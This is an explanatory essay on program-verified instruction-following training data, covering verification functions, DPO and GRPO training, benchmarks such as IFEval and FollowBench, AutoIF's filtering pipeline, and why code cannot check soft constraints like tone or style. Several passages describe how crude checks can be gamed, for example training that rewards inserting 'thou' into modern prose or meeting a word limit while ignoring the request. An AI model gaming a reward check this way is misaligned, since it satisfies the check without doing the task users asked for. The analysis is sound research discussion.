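# Program-verified instruction data and the instructions no program can check

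## Instructions, constraints and ways of checking them

Program-verified instruction data is training material for large language models. Each item pairs an instruction with a short program that tests whether an answer follows it. Developers use the results to select answers for a model to learn from, or to reward the model during training. The method is popular because running a short program takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. But people also give many instructions that no short program can test.

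A request might read, "Write a condolence note to my neighbour, whose mother has died. Keep it under 80 words, make it warm but not sentimental, and mention the garden." It contains several constraints, which are requirements an answer can meet or break. The word limit is a hard constraint because a short program can check it on the text of the answer. "Warm but not sentimental" is a soft constraint because checking it requires understanding what the note means. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using length as its example of a hard constraint and style as its example of a soft one.

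The requirement to mention the garden is harder to check. A program can search for the word "garden", but it would also accept a note that says "garden-variety grief", which is surely not what the user wanted. That note would be a false pass, an answer that violates the instruction but passes the check.

The request also leaves a lot open, such as whether the note should recall something about the mother or offer help. The user set no constraint on either, but the note can still go badly wrong there. A request like this is open-ended because it has many good answers and no complete list of constraints defines them, however many countable conditions the user attaches.

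A verification function is a program that checks an answer y and returns true or false. For the word limit, f(y) splits the note at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns true if there are fewer than 80. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition: the function returns true when the answer correctly follows the instruction.

Programs can misjudge even hard constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break an exact text match, and the program rejects a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose score accepts an answer if it passes unchanged or after removing any combination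 of the bold markers, the first line and the last line, which makes eight versions in all. This accepts the email with the bold sentence, but it can also pass an overlong answer because the checker has removed the first line.

### Training on the verdicts

The simplest way to use a verification function is to select answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a model's weights to make a good answer to an instruction more probable. The developer can sample several answers to an instruction, run the function on each and train only on those that pass, leaving the failed answers unused.

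Preference training puts the failures to work. Its common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for pairs of answers that people had ranked. A program can supply the ranking instead: y⁺ is an answer that passed and y⁻ one that failed. For a single pair, the quantity that training minimises is

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

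Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. Minimizing this quantity makes the passing answer more probable relative to the failing one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections.

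In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces fresh answers throughout training and a checker scores each one. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a family of open models, introduced RLVR as a last stage after SFT and preference training. The experiments on instruction following often pair it with an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives each answer an advantage:

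Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. A separate term keeps the model close to a reference copy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt, so GRPO often uses many samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Peng and colleagues used 16.

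Suppose a model writes 16 condolence notes, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is under 80 words and 0 otherwise. If four notes are under the limit, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each short note gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each long one about −0.58. A tender short note and a brusque short note get the same advantage, so any improvement in tone is a side effect. Once all 16 notes are under the limit, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt provides no further training signal.

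### What the benchmarks measure, and who scores them

The benchmarks that can measure such side effects differ a good deal. The most common is IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, which has 541 prompts covering 25 types of hard constraint, such as including a keyword, answering in JSON (a structured data format) or avoiding commas. A program does all the scoring, either per prompt, where every constraint in the prompt must hold, or per constraint. On the strict score, GPT-4 reached 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per constraint in November 2023.

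By 2025 IFEval had become too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and concluded that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of constraint. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new types of hard constraint and 300 prompts, built on user prompts that the researchers held back from public release. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. A program again scores the responses, so a higher score on IFBench is evidence that training carried over to unfamiliar hard constraints, but it is not evidence about tone.

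(Confusingly, a 2025 benchmark for reward models by Peng et al. has the same name. Peng et al.'s reward benchmark, as it is safer to call it, supplies an instruction and two answers and tests whether a scoring method picks the one that follows the instruction better.)

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 820 instructions with constraints on content, situation, style, format and the imitation of examples, plus a mixed category. Most start from a simple request and add one constraint at a time, up to five. Rules score the closed-ended instructions. A model judge, which is a language model that decides whether an answer meets a constraint, scores the open-ended ones, nearly half of the total. The judge was a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and its prompt included the earlier, simpler versions of each instruction. On 100 sampled cases, it agreed with the majority of three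 human experts 88% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed among themselves (85%).

FollowBench's two main scores are the "Hard Satisfaction Rate", which is the share of instructions with every constraint met, and the "Soft Satisfaction Rate", which is the average share of constraints met. The words "hard" and "soft" in these names don't refer to hard and soft constraints.

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 instructions in Chinese, with constraints in ten categories. GPT-4o judges every constraint, including word counts that a program could check exactly. On answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of three experts at a kappa of 0.77, where kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. That is decent agreement, but the comparison covered only one fairly weak model.

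AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality rather than compliance with listed constraints, using 805 instructions of the kind that people typed into an early chatbot demonstration. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability of preferring the tested model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The original version favored long answers. The same GPT-4 Turbo model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the paper by Dubois and colleagues, fitted a regression to separate the effect of length from the rest, then set the length difference to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. *RainbowPO* (2024) calls this corrected version "AlpacaEval 2". The correction matters here because training on length limits can easily change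 how long a model's answers are.

A model can also score higher than another on general quality but follow constraints less well. Jiang and colleagues compared WizardLM-13B, an open model, with GPT-3.5. WizardLM scored higher on the original AlpacaEval (89.2 against 86.3), but on FollowBench it satisfied an average of 2.2 consecutive levels of added constraints, against 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

Peng and colleagues tested on three other benchmarks. Multi-IF extends instruction following to several languages and several turns of conversation, SysBench covers the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, and MT-Bench is another test of general quality with a model as judge.

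FollowBench and CFBench are the ones that invite misreading. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reasons that FollowBench relies on strong models as evaluators, and therefore uses it to test generalization to instructions that code cannot verify. This moves too fast. One of FollowBench's own format examples asks for a table in which no explanation exceeds 20 words. A program could check that. The use of a model judge is a fact about how the researchers chose to score an answer, and the constraint underneath may still be a hard one. (The 2026 paper also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, so its scores are not comparable with those that Jiang and colleagues published.)

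Of the 4,108 constraints in CFBench, 559 are numerical and 411 concern format. Together they make up about 24% of the total, not counting content constraints that only require certain words. If training raised a model's success on those 970 constraints from 60% to 80% and changed nothing else, the overall share of constraints met would rise by nearly five points, with no gain in style or relevance. The share of instructions with every constraint met could rise more, because correcting one word count can be enough to make a failed instruction pass.

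Models also have the most obvious room to improve on countable constraints. Zhang and colleagues broke down the results of eight leading models and found them all poor at meeting word and sentence counts, and better at matching a style to an audience. A rise in the total score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved on soft constraints. A breakdown by type of constraint, before and after training, would show whether it has.

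### What "usable" could mean

Is program-verified data usable for requests that no program can check? People who disagree about this may be answering different questions.

The most ambitious reading is that training a model only on hard constraints also makes it better at soft ones. In the condolence example, practice at word limits would also make the notes warmer, or at least warm when the user asks for warmth. Dong and colleagues make a similar claim, that training on checkable instructions significantly benefits more complex ones that simple code cannot verify. Peng and colleagues suggest that patterns of instruction following may be inherently generalizable, which would explain such an effect. But they also used a model judge to reward soft constraints during training, so we can't tell from their gains what program checks alone would have achieved.

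A more modest use is as one part of a mixed reward. A program counts the words in the note, a model judge assesses its warmth, and the training reward combines the two. Peng and colleagues average a 0-or-1 score from code and a 0-or-1 score from the judge, so a note that is short but cold earns 0.5. This can work even if the data produces no transfer at all, as long as the program does its share of the checking better than the judge would or with less compute.

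Program-verified data might also help to train or test the model judge. A program can label thousands of answers as passing or failing, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels would expose a judge that cannot count. It is much less clear whether a judge that counts well also judges warmth well. Peng and colleagues trained a small judge, with 7 billion parameters, to check soft constraints, but it learned from the verdicts of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Their experiment shows that a small judge can be good enough for RLVR, but not whether it could have learned anything about tone from a program's verdicts.

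## How program-verified instruction data is made

Developers can write verification functions by hand, which is slow, or have a language model write them, which is fast but produces some functions that check the wrong thing. In June 2024, Dong and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, published AutoIF, an automated method that Alibaba also used in training the Qwen2-Instruct models. Most of AutoIF's steps exist to catch bad functions and bad training examples.

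### From a seed to a tested function

AutoIF starts from 36 seed instructions, which Dong and colleagues wrote by hand. Each contains a single constraint, such as "Respond with a six-word story". A language model, the supervisor, then writes up to 100 new instructions for each seed, which gives at most 3,600 before AutoIF removes duplicates. The prompt asks for instructions about format rather than style, and only ones that a Python function can easily evaluate. (Some of the seeds don't meet that standard. One asks for a famous movie quote worked in "seamlessly", while the prompt lists almost the same request, with a historical quote, as an example to avoid.)

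Suppose one of the new instructions is "Answer in exactly three sentences." The example and its numbers are hypothetical, but the steps are AutoIF's. The supervisor gets a prompt asking for a function that checks the instruction, plus three test cases. A test case is a sample answer together with the verdict, true or false, that a correct function should return. Any single function may be wrong, so AutoIF repeats the prompt. Four repeats give four functions and twelve test cases. The functions work like this:

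- A counts the full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and returns true if there are three.
- B splits the answer at those same marks, throws away empty pieces, and returns true if three pieces remain.
- C works like B but splits only at full stops.
- D also splits only at full stops, but it keeps the empty piece that the split leaves after the last one. Three ordinary sentences therefore count as four pieces, and two sentences count as three.

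AutoIF runs every function on every test case.

| Sample answer | Test cases | Expected verdict | Functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences, all ending in full stops | 4 | true | A, B, C |
| One sentence | 3 | false | A, B, C, D |
| Two sentences, both ending in full stops | 3 | false | A, B, C |
| "Who knows? Not me. Ask Ann!" | 1 | true | A, B |
| Four sentences, which the supervisor miscounted as three | 1 | true | none |

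AutoIF keeps a function if it runs without an error and agrees with more than half of the test cases. A and B agree with 11 of the 12, C with 10 and D with only 3, so AutoIF drops D. It keeps a test case if more than half of the functions agree with it. This rule correctly removes the miscounted case, but it also removes "Who knows? Not me. Ask Ann!", the only test that exposed the flaw in C, because only two of the four functions get it right. If AutoIF dropped D before scoring the tests, two of the three remaining functions would agree with that case and it would stay. AutoIF keeps the instruction if at least one function and one test case are left.

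This cross-check compares functions and tests that all came from the same model, so it can't catch a mistake that most of them share. For example, A, B and C all treat the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence, so they would accept "Dr. Lee built it. It sold well." as three sentences.

The next filter, back-translation, looks for functions that check something other than the instruction. The supervisor reads a function's code and writes the instruction that it appears to check. For function A, this might be "Use exactly three sentence-ending punctuation marks." A small entailment model, mDeBERTa, then compares the original instruction with the back-translated one and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If all the functions had counted lines instead of sentences, this filter might catch the mistake. AutoIF removes only the contradictions, about 15% of the instructions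 at this stage, so a function that checks something different can stay if the label is neutral.

At this point a model is already making judgments about meaning. No program decides whether "three sentences" and "three sentence-ending marks" are close enough.

### Adding requests and answers

A request for three sentences usually comes with a topic, so AutoIF attaches each instruction to 16 random user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The supervisor writes eight answers to each combination, which makes 128 answers for the three-sentence instruction. AutoIF keeps an answer if it passes more than half of the remaining functions, as 84 of the 128 might.

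Pairing instructions with queries at random produces some combinations that no response can satisfy. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request for a news article paired with an instruction that limits the answer to two words. A two-word answer would pass the length check, but it wouldn't be a news article. If such answers stayed in the data, the model would learn to satisfy the constraint and ignore the request.

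The researchers thought this kind of clash was too subtle for the entailment model, so they had the supervisor read the query, the instruction and the answer and score how well they fit together from 1 to 10 (the scale in the prompt starts at 0). The prompt includes a warning that an answer may be less helpful than usual because it has to follow the instruction strictly, and the supervisor judges whether it still answers the query. With a three-sentence limit, an answer to "What is a database index?" should score well, but an answer to "Write lesson plans for the whole week" probably won't. AutoIF drops every answer that scores below 8, so if 30 of the 84 answers score 8 or more, those 30 become training examples.

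AutoIF's data is only partly program-verified. Programs check the constraint, but a language model has already screened the answers for relevance, which programs can't check. If a model trained on this data gives more relevant answers, the improvement can't be attributed to the program checks alone.

The remaining answers are used directly for supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, AutoIF pairs an answer that passes more than half of the functions with one that fails all of them, and leaves out the answers in between. In an online version, the model being trained writes new answers, and the functions are used to sort them into pairs. This stage doesn't score relevance again, so it relies on the earlier filter to have removed unworkable combinations.

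### What gets through

The filters still let bad data through. Dong and colleagues print seven examples, each with an instruction, a query, an answer and a function. In one, the instruction asks for an answer "under 50 characters", but the function also accepts exactly 50. In another, the instruction asks for fewer than twenty words, but the function accepts twenty.

Those errors are small compared with the ones in the function for a five-line verse with an AABBA rhyme. It compares only the last character of each line and checks for the pattern AAABB. The printed poem passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. A proper limerick whose last characters followed the AABBA pattern would fail.

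In both examples that combine two constraints, the printed answer fails the printed function. One asks for a series of words, each with a higher Scrabble score than the one before. The answer is "Sky Rain Wind Storm", but "Sky" scores 10 and "Rain" scores 4. Other functions that the researchers didn't print may have accepted these answers, or someone may have made a mistake in preparing the examples. Seven examples are too few to estimate an error rate, although the researchers chose these seven to print.

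### What the filters are worth

Dong and colleagues tested the filters by removing them and training again. They used Qwen2-7B as the student model and Qwen2-72B as the supervisor, both from 2024, and trained with SFT followed by online DPO. The IFEval column below gives the loose score per constraint. The FollowBench column gives the average share of constraints met, as judged by GPT-4.

| Filter removed | IFEval | FollowBench |
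|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| Back-translation | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Relevance scoring | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| Cross-check of functions and tests | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| All of them | −3.8 | −2.6 |

These losses are large relative to the gains from training. Qwen2-7B started at 53.4 on IFEval. The full method raised its score by 4.5 points, but training without the filters raised it by only 0.7, so nearly all of the benefit on IFEval depended on filtering. On FollowBench, training on unfiltered data still gained 1.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the full method.

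The relevance score matters more here than back-translation, even on IFEval, where a program does all the scoring. Removing answers that ignore the user's request apparently also helps a model learn to count and format.

The losses on IFEval from removing each of the three filters alone add up to 7.1 points, almost twice the loss from removing all three together. Each filter therefore helps more when the others are in place, which fits the researchers' view that the filters reinforce one another. But the differences are small, and some of this may well be noise, even with scores averaged over five runs.

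A threshold of one half is also rather lenient. When the researchers required a larger share of functions and tests to agree, they kept less data, but the trained model did better. For answers, performance peaked at a threshold of 0.8 and fell when every function had to agree. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses a stricter rule. A model writes one function per constraint, and the function must run and score above 80% on six model-written test cases, which means passing at least five. If it fails, the model rewrites it. However, no vote removes bad tests, so two wrong labels among the six are enough to reject a correct function.

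The choice of supervisor affects how much data is kept. The share of samples with a relevance score above 8 was 26% for LLaMA3-70B, 28% for Qwen2-72B and 34% for GPT-4. The final SFT sets kept smaller shares, respectively 15,000 of 85,000 samples, 10,000 of 123,000 and 25,000 of 210,000. The supervisors rank in the same order on MBPP, a coding test, as they do on the share scoring above 8, and Dong and colleagues conclude that coding ability substantially affects data quality. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, especially since GPT-4 was better at many things besides code.

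When Dong and colleagues replaced Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 as supervisor, the same student's IFEval score rose from 57.9 to 69.4, but its FollowBench score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. In a later test, they used a supervisor with only 3 billion parameters, and the student still reached 56.8 on IFEval, though only 53.0 on FollowBench. Newer supervisors should write fewer broken functions, but the relevance filter would still be needed to remove impossible requests, such as a two-word news article.

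### Writing the functions by hand

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a verification function by hand for each of the 29 types of constraint in their training set, IFTrain. They collected ideas for new constraints from people who use language models, and wrote other constraints to cover basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting. IFTrain's constraints include putting every word in square brackets and using no full stops anywhere in the response.

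Many of the constraints are templates with blanks, such as a word that must appear N times. The same checking function works for any word and number, so one template can produce a huge number of different instructions.

To build a training prompt, the researchers take a random request from the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data and add between one and six constraints. The constraints come from IFTrain and from the 25 types in IFEval, with a wider range of values in the blanks. Most of their experiments used about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

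Some constraints can't be combined because they contradict each other. For example, a response can't use "garden" five times if it may not repeat any word. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of such conflicts and avoid those combinations. A dictionary that lists only pairs would still miss some conflicts. "At most two sentences", "exactly five words per sentence" and "at least 20 words" are compatible two at a time, but no response can meet all three.

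The dictionary also doesn't prevent clashes between a constraint and the request, which AutoIF's relevance score is meant to catch. People checked that every request in the IFBench test set suited its constraint, but the training recipe draws its requests at random. It's hard to imagine a good answer to one prompt that the researchers print, which combines a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit with a requirement for at least 972 words and at least five uses of the word "interview".

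IFTrain needs no stored answers, because the model writes its own during RLVR, 16 for each prompt. For a prompt with n constraints, the reward for an answer is

R = v₁·m₁·w₁ + v₂·m₂·w₂ + … + vₙ·mₙ·wₙ

Here vᵢ is the reward from the function for constraint i, mᵢ is a multiplier and wᵢ is a weight. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and all the multipliers and weights are 1, then R is the number of constraints met.

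A prompt might ask for a condolence note that is under 80 words, contains the word "garden" and has no exclamation marks, with one point for each requirement met. A short note that omits "garden" and a long note that includes it both score 2 if they have no exclamation marks. If the developer doubles the weight on length, the short note scores 3 and the long one still scores 2.

Adding up the rewards gives partial credit, which is useful in GRPO because identical rewards provide no training signal. Even if none of the 16 answers meets all six constraints in a prompt, one that meets five scores higher than one that meets two. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* multiplies the verdicts instead, so a single failure brings the result to 0. This suits its purpose of picking positive examples for preference pairs, where a partly correct answer would be a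 poor model to copy.

### The price of one more constraint type

The price per type matters because, as Pyatkin and colleagues found, training on a larger variety of constraints helps models with unfamiliar ones.

Adding a constraint with AutoIF takes compute but almost no human time. The supervisor writes several functions and sets of tests, translates the functions back into instructions, produces 128 answers and scores the ones that pass. Most of those answers are discarded. The new instruction may closely resemble one of the 36 seeds, and perhaps nobody has read the functions that check it.

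To add a constraint type to IFTrain, a person has to think of the constraint, write and test its function, choose values for the blanks and check for conflicts with the existing types. IFTrain and IFEval together have 54 types, so the next one could require 54 comparisons. After that, making more prompts takes very little work, and other researchers can reuse the function. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* still used the same 29 IFTrain types for training in August 2026. The public version of the recipe can add IFEval's 25 types, while IFBench's 58 are reserved for testing.

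Researchers can also write a small set of checking functions first and then look for prompts to use them on. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracts constraints from existing prompts and matches them to a fixed list of types that code can check. About 5,000 prompts from a dataset called VerInstruct yielded 8,887 constraints, or 1.78 per prompt. Three types made up 71.5% of them: including a given text, having a set number of paragraphs, and beginning with a given text. The extraction also found a constraint on the language of the answer, but the researchers left it out because the list had no type for it.

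With this method, adding a constraint type takes one more function and one more entry in the list, but the benefit depends on how often people ask for that type. The sixth most common type, which governs how a particular paragraph begins, accounted for 4.5% of the constraints. A developer could write many more functions for rare requests and barely increase the share of prompts that code can check.

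The amount of data per type may matter less than the effort of producing it suggests. With GPT-4 as supervisor, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with SFT and then with only 1/64 of their preference pairs, or about 230. This raised its loose prompt-level score on IFEval by 11.4 points, to nearly 55%. Most of the gain came from SFT on the full dataset, which had already brought the model to 52.9%.

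## Which instructions a program can and cannot check

AutoIF throws away every instruction for which it can't find a working verification function. Dong and colleagues do this for quality control, but it also determines which kinds of instruction end up in the data.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate instructions, of which 800 are hard constraints and 200 are soft, and AutoIF finds a function that passes its filters for 70% of the hard ones and 5% of the soft ones. The dataset would then have 560 hard constraints and 10 soft ones. Ten times as many candidates would yield 5,600 hard constraints and 100 soft ones, so the soft share would stay under 2%. Even those 100 are suspect, because the functions and the tests may be based on the same crude interpretation of a soft constraint.

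Because of this selection effect, it helps to distinguish scaling in number from scaling in kind, which means adding requirements that the earlier data couldn't represent. AutoIF scales very well in number. The 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote by hand add variety, but all of them are hard constraints.

Dong and colleagues give the example of an instruction that asks for text in Shakespearean style, no more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. AutoIF can produce any number of length limits, but it has no reliable way to produce the style constraint. The researchers present checkable instructions as an initial focus and claim only that a significant portion of instructions can be checked with code.

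### Four obstacles

A short program cannot reliably check instructions that depend on meaning, such as a request for a sarcastic reply. The reply "What a wonderful idea" is sarcastic if the idea was terrible and sincere if it was good. The program could look for stock phrases such as "oh, great", but sincere people use those too. A much larger program could do better, but the obvious candidate is a language model, so the check would be subject to that model's errors.

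Some instructions depend on earlier parts of the conversation. For example, "Answer for the reader described above" might refer to a nurse who has never studied statistics. A verification function f(y) receives only the answer y, so it has no access to the description. Passing it the whole conversation wouldn't help much, because it would still have to determine what such a nurse already knows.

Context can also determine whether a constraint applies. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AGENTIF*, a benchmark of instructions for AI agents (systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks): flag a response if it contains sensitive content. A program can easily check for the flag, but it must first determine whether the content is sensitive.

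Clashes between an instruction and its task, like the two-word news article, can occur even when instructions and queries aren't paired at random. If a doctor asks for a summary of a drug trial in at most ten words, a summary that leaves out a dangerous side effect will pass the length check, even though the word limit has ruined it.

Test designers run into this problem too. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, drops 71 tasks because each contains one of four IFBench constraint types that can't be combined with free-form topics or other constraints.

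A constraint may also hurt a model's performance when a good answer is possible. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) sets out a way to measure this. The researchers collect tasks that a model has already solved and derive constraints from its successful answers. Those answers already meet the constraints, so adding them can't make a task impossible. If the model fails when the prompt states the constraints, they have interfered with its ability to solve the task.

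A user could say which of two conflicting requirements matters more, but this seems to be rare. About a quarter of the instructions in AGENTIF contain a "meta constraint", a rule about other rules. Only 1.0% of those meta constraints set such a priority.

**No stated constraint.** *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) instructs a model to sort real requests by whether they contain constraints. One example it gives of a request without constraints comes from a user who has 100 dollars and wants to make money from it quickly, with good returns. The request lists no requirement that a program could check, so a plan to buy lottery tickets wouldn't violate any. The line is blurry, though, because the same instructions classify a request for an app idea with "a fun twist" as constrained, and wanting quick money seems at least as specific.

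### Searching for "thou"

Developers can often write a program that checks for something associated with a soft constraint. For Shakespearean style, the program might return true if the answer contains "thou". That check would accept an answer that uses "thou" but is otherwise written in modern English, and it would reject a Shakespearean answer that doesn't use the word.

A program that tests for Shakespearean style by looking for "thou" as a separate word wrongly accepts "Thou must restart the router", which has nothing else of Shakespeare in it. It wrongly rejects two examples that Shakespeare wrote: the line "If music be the food of love, play on" and all of Sonnet 116, which begins "Let me not to the marriage of true minds".

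If the program searches for the letters "thou" without checking that they form a whole word, it accepts Sonnet 116 only because the poem contains "although" and "though". It also accepts any modern text containing "without" or "thousand".

With a longer word list, the program would accept more real Shakespeare, but also more modern sentences with one old word. Requiring several old words would exclude some of those sentences, but also more real Shakespeare. No word list or threshold fixes both errors, because the style also depends on imagery, rhythm and word order. Even a program that checked rhythm correctly would accept dull verse.

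AutoIF's filters might not catch this. If the supervisor model uses "thou" in its positive test cases but not in the negative ones, the function passes every test. Back-translation would turn the function into something like "Use the word 'thou'", which doesn't contradict a request for Shakespearean style, so the instruction could stay in the data. Training would then reward a model for inserting "thou" into otherwise modern prose.

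### A test with pairs of answers

Before their VERIF training experiments, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot test that helps show how much this matters for a mixture of ordinary constraints. They used the reward benchmark that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had built for *Agentic Reward Modeling*, which adds programmatic checks to the usual models of human preference.

The benchmark has 444 pairs of answers. For each instruction, GPT-4o wrote eight answers, and the researchers paired one that met every constraint with one that didn't. The hard constraints cover length, format and keywords, and the soft ones cover content and style.

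The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better answer in 2025. In the "hard" column, the worse answer violates only hard constraints, and in the "soft" column only soft ones.

| Method | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

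Code gets only 13.2% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is probably because it often gives both answers the same score, and such a tie counts as an error.

Suppose an instruction sets a word limit, requires a keyword and asks for a formal tone. Two answers meet the limit and contain the keyword, but one is chatty. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, the code score is the average of the 0-or-1 results for the hard constraints, here length and keyword, so both answers get (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Both checks are correct, but the score doesn't reflect the difference in tone.

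The effect of ties is easy to work out. If t is the share of ties, a is the accuracy on the remaining pairs and c is the credit for a tie, then

score = (1 − t)·a + t·c

If ties earn half credit (c = 0.5), the score falls below 50% only when the code prefers the worse answer more often than the better one. The score can be very low if ties earn no credit (c = 0). A score of 13.2% would then mean that the code tied on about 74% of the pairs if it guessed at random on the rest, or about 87% if it was always right on the rest.

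The claim that ties count as errors is an inference from the scores, but another result in *Agentic Reward Modeling* fits it. Llama3-8B Instruct got only 2.6% on JudgeBench, which also has two answers to choose from. Guessing would score far higher, so ties or unusable replies probably counted as errors there too.

QwQ-32B could therefore have scored 48.1% on soft constraints without guessing. It might have been right on 48% of the pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on 42%. Most of its preferences would then be correct, making them useful for training. Likewise, its 31.5% on hard constraints may mean that it often failed to detect a missing keyword or an overlong answer, not that it preferred the worse answer. Peng and colleagues found it particularly poor on keywords and length.

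The combination matches or beats the better single method in every column, so the two methods complement each other. Peng and colleagues also conclude that advanced language models can reliably check soft constraints, but 48.1% is weak support for "reliably", even if most of the errors are ties.

Code also does poorly on hard constraints, which should be its strength, failing on almost 40% of those pairs. One reason may be that the benchmark paraphrases the constraints into the request instead of listing them, so a model has to find each constraint before it can write code to check it. If it misses a word limit, both answers pass the remaining checks and the result is another tie.

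### How often people set checkable constraints

The usual lists of hard constraints poorly match what people ask for. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) introduced RealInstruct, a collection of instructions from real users of AI assistants. Only 6.3% of its constraints overlap with the 25 types in IFEval, and 11 of those types never appear in RealInstruct.

Code may be able to check more than 6.3% of what people ask for, since IFEval is one fixed list and a developer could write functions for many constraints that aren't on it. Still, the figure suggests that a model can get much better at IFEval's constraint types while ordinary users see little direct benefit.

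WildIFEval is larger, with 7,523 tasks and 24,731 distinct constraints. The tasks come from people who used Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o split each request into separate constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 sorted them into eight types. The most common types are instructions to include or avoid something and instructions to focus on or emphasise something.

Most of these types include both hard constraints, which a short program could check, and soft constraints, which it couldn't, as the invented examples below show.

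| Type in WildIFEval | Checkable by a short program | Not checkable by a short program |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Include the word "garden" | Avoid clichés |
| Focus or emphasis | Name the company in every paragraph | Concentrate on the causes |
| Length | Use fewer than 300 words | Keep it brief |
| Format and structure | Use a table with two columns | Put the arguments in a logical order |
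| Editing | Leave the first paragraph unchanged | Fix the awkward sentences |
| Style and tone | Use no contractions | Sound relaxed |
| Persona and role | Sign the letter "Captain Reed" | Write as a patient teacher |
| Quality | Use only words from a given dictionary | Make the explanation accurate |

We therefore can't work out from a breakdown by type what share of the constraints a program can check. This is especially a problem for the two most common types. "Include" may refer to a word, which a program can find, or to an idea, which a writer could express in many ways. Focus and emphasis usually require a judgment about the whole answer.

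WildIFEval also gives a reason to value program checks. Lior and colleagues found that all 14 models they tested consistently had trouble with length. Most of the failures they examined by hand involved length, particularly exact numbers of words, syllables or characters. Models did better on focus and emphasis. As in CFBench, models have obvious room to improve on constraints that code checks easily. However, the scores may be unreliable because DeepSeek-V3 assigned them, and language models often count badly.

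These figures leave out most requests that state no constraint. After removing coding, toxic and non-English requests, Lior and colleagues kept only the 10% of tasks that a model classified with the most confidence as containing constraints. They chose this cutoff for data quality, so some of the other 90% may also have had constraints. But even a perfect count of checkable constraints in WildIFEval would overstate how much of ordinary use a program could check.

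AGENTIF has 707 instructions for agents, based on 50 agent applications, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industry. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, for a total of 8,415. Qi and colleagues classify 38.5% of the constraints as formatting, 15.0% as rules about tools and 46.5% as semantic.

Formatting and tools add up to 53.5%, but this isn't the checkable share either. The semantic category includes required keywords, which code can find. The formatting category includes instructions such as explaining a concept in three steps, where a program can count the numbered items but can't check whether each is a real step in the explanation. A reasonable guess is that code can check about half of the constraints.

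That would still be far more than 6.3%. Part of the gap arises because one figure is a guess about what any possible code could check, while the other measures overlap with a single list. But developers also have reason to write checkable rules. If another program has to read an agent's output, a missing bracket can break the application, whereas a person asking for a birthday poem rarely needs such exact formatting. The mix in AGENTIF mainly reflects developers' instructions, since GPT-4o drafted the users' queries and human annotators then rewrote them.

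Program-verified data should therefore be more useful for agents than for casual conversation, though AGENTIF also has many rules that are hard to check in isolation. Conditional constraints make up 19.6% of its constraints. Another 10.6% are implied by examples in the prompt, such as a sample answer in Shakespearean English whose style the model should imitate even though the prompt doesn't name it.

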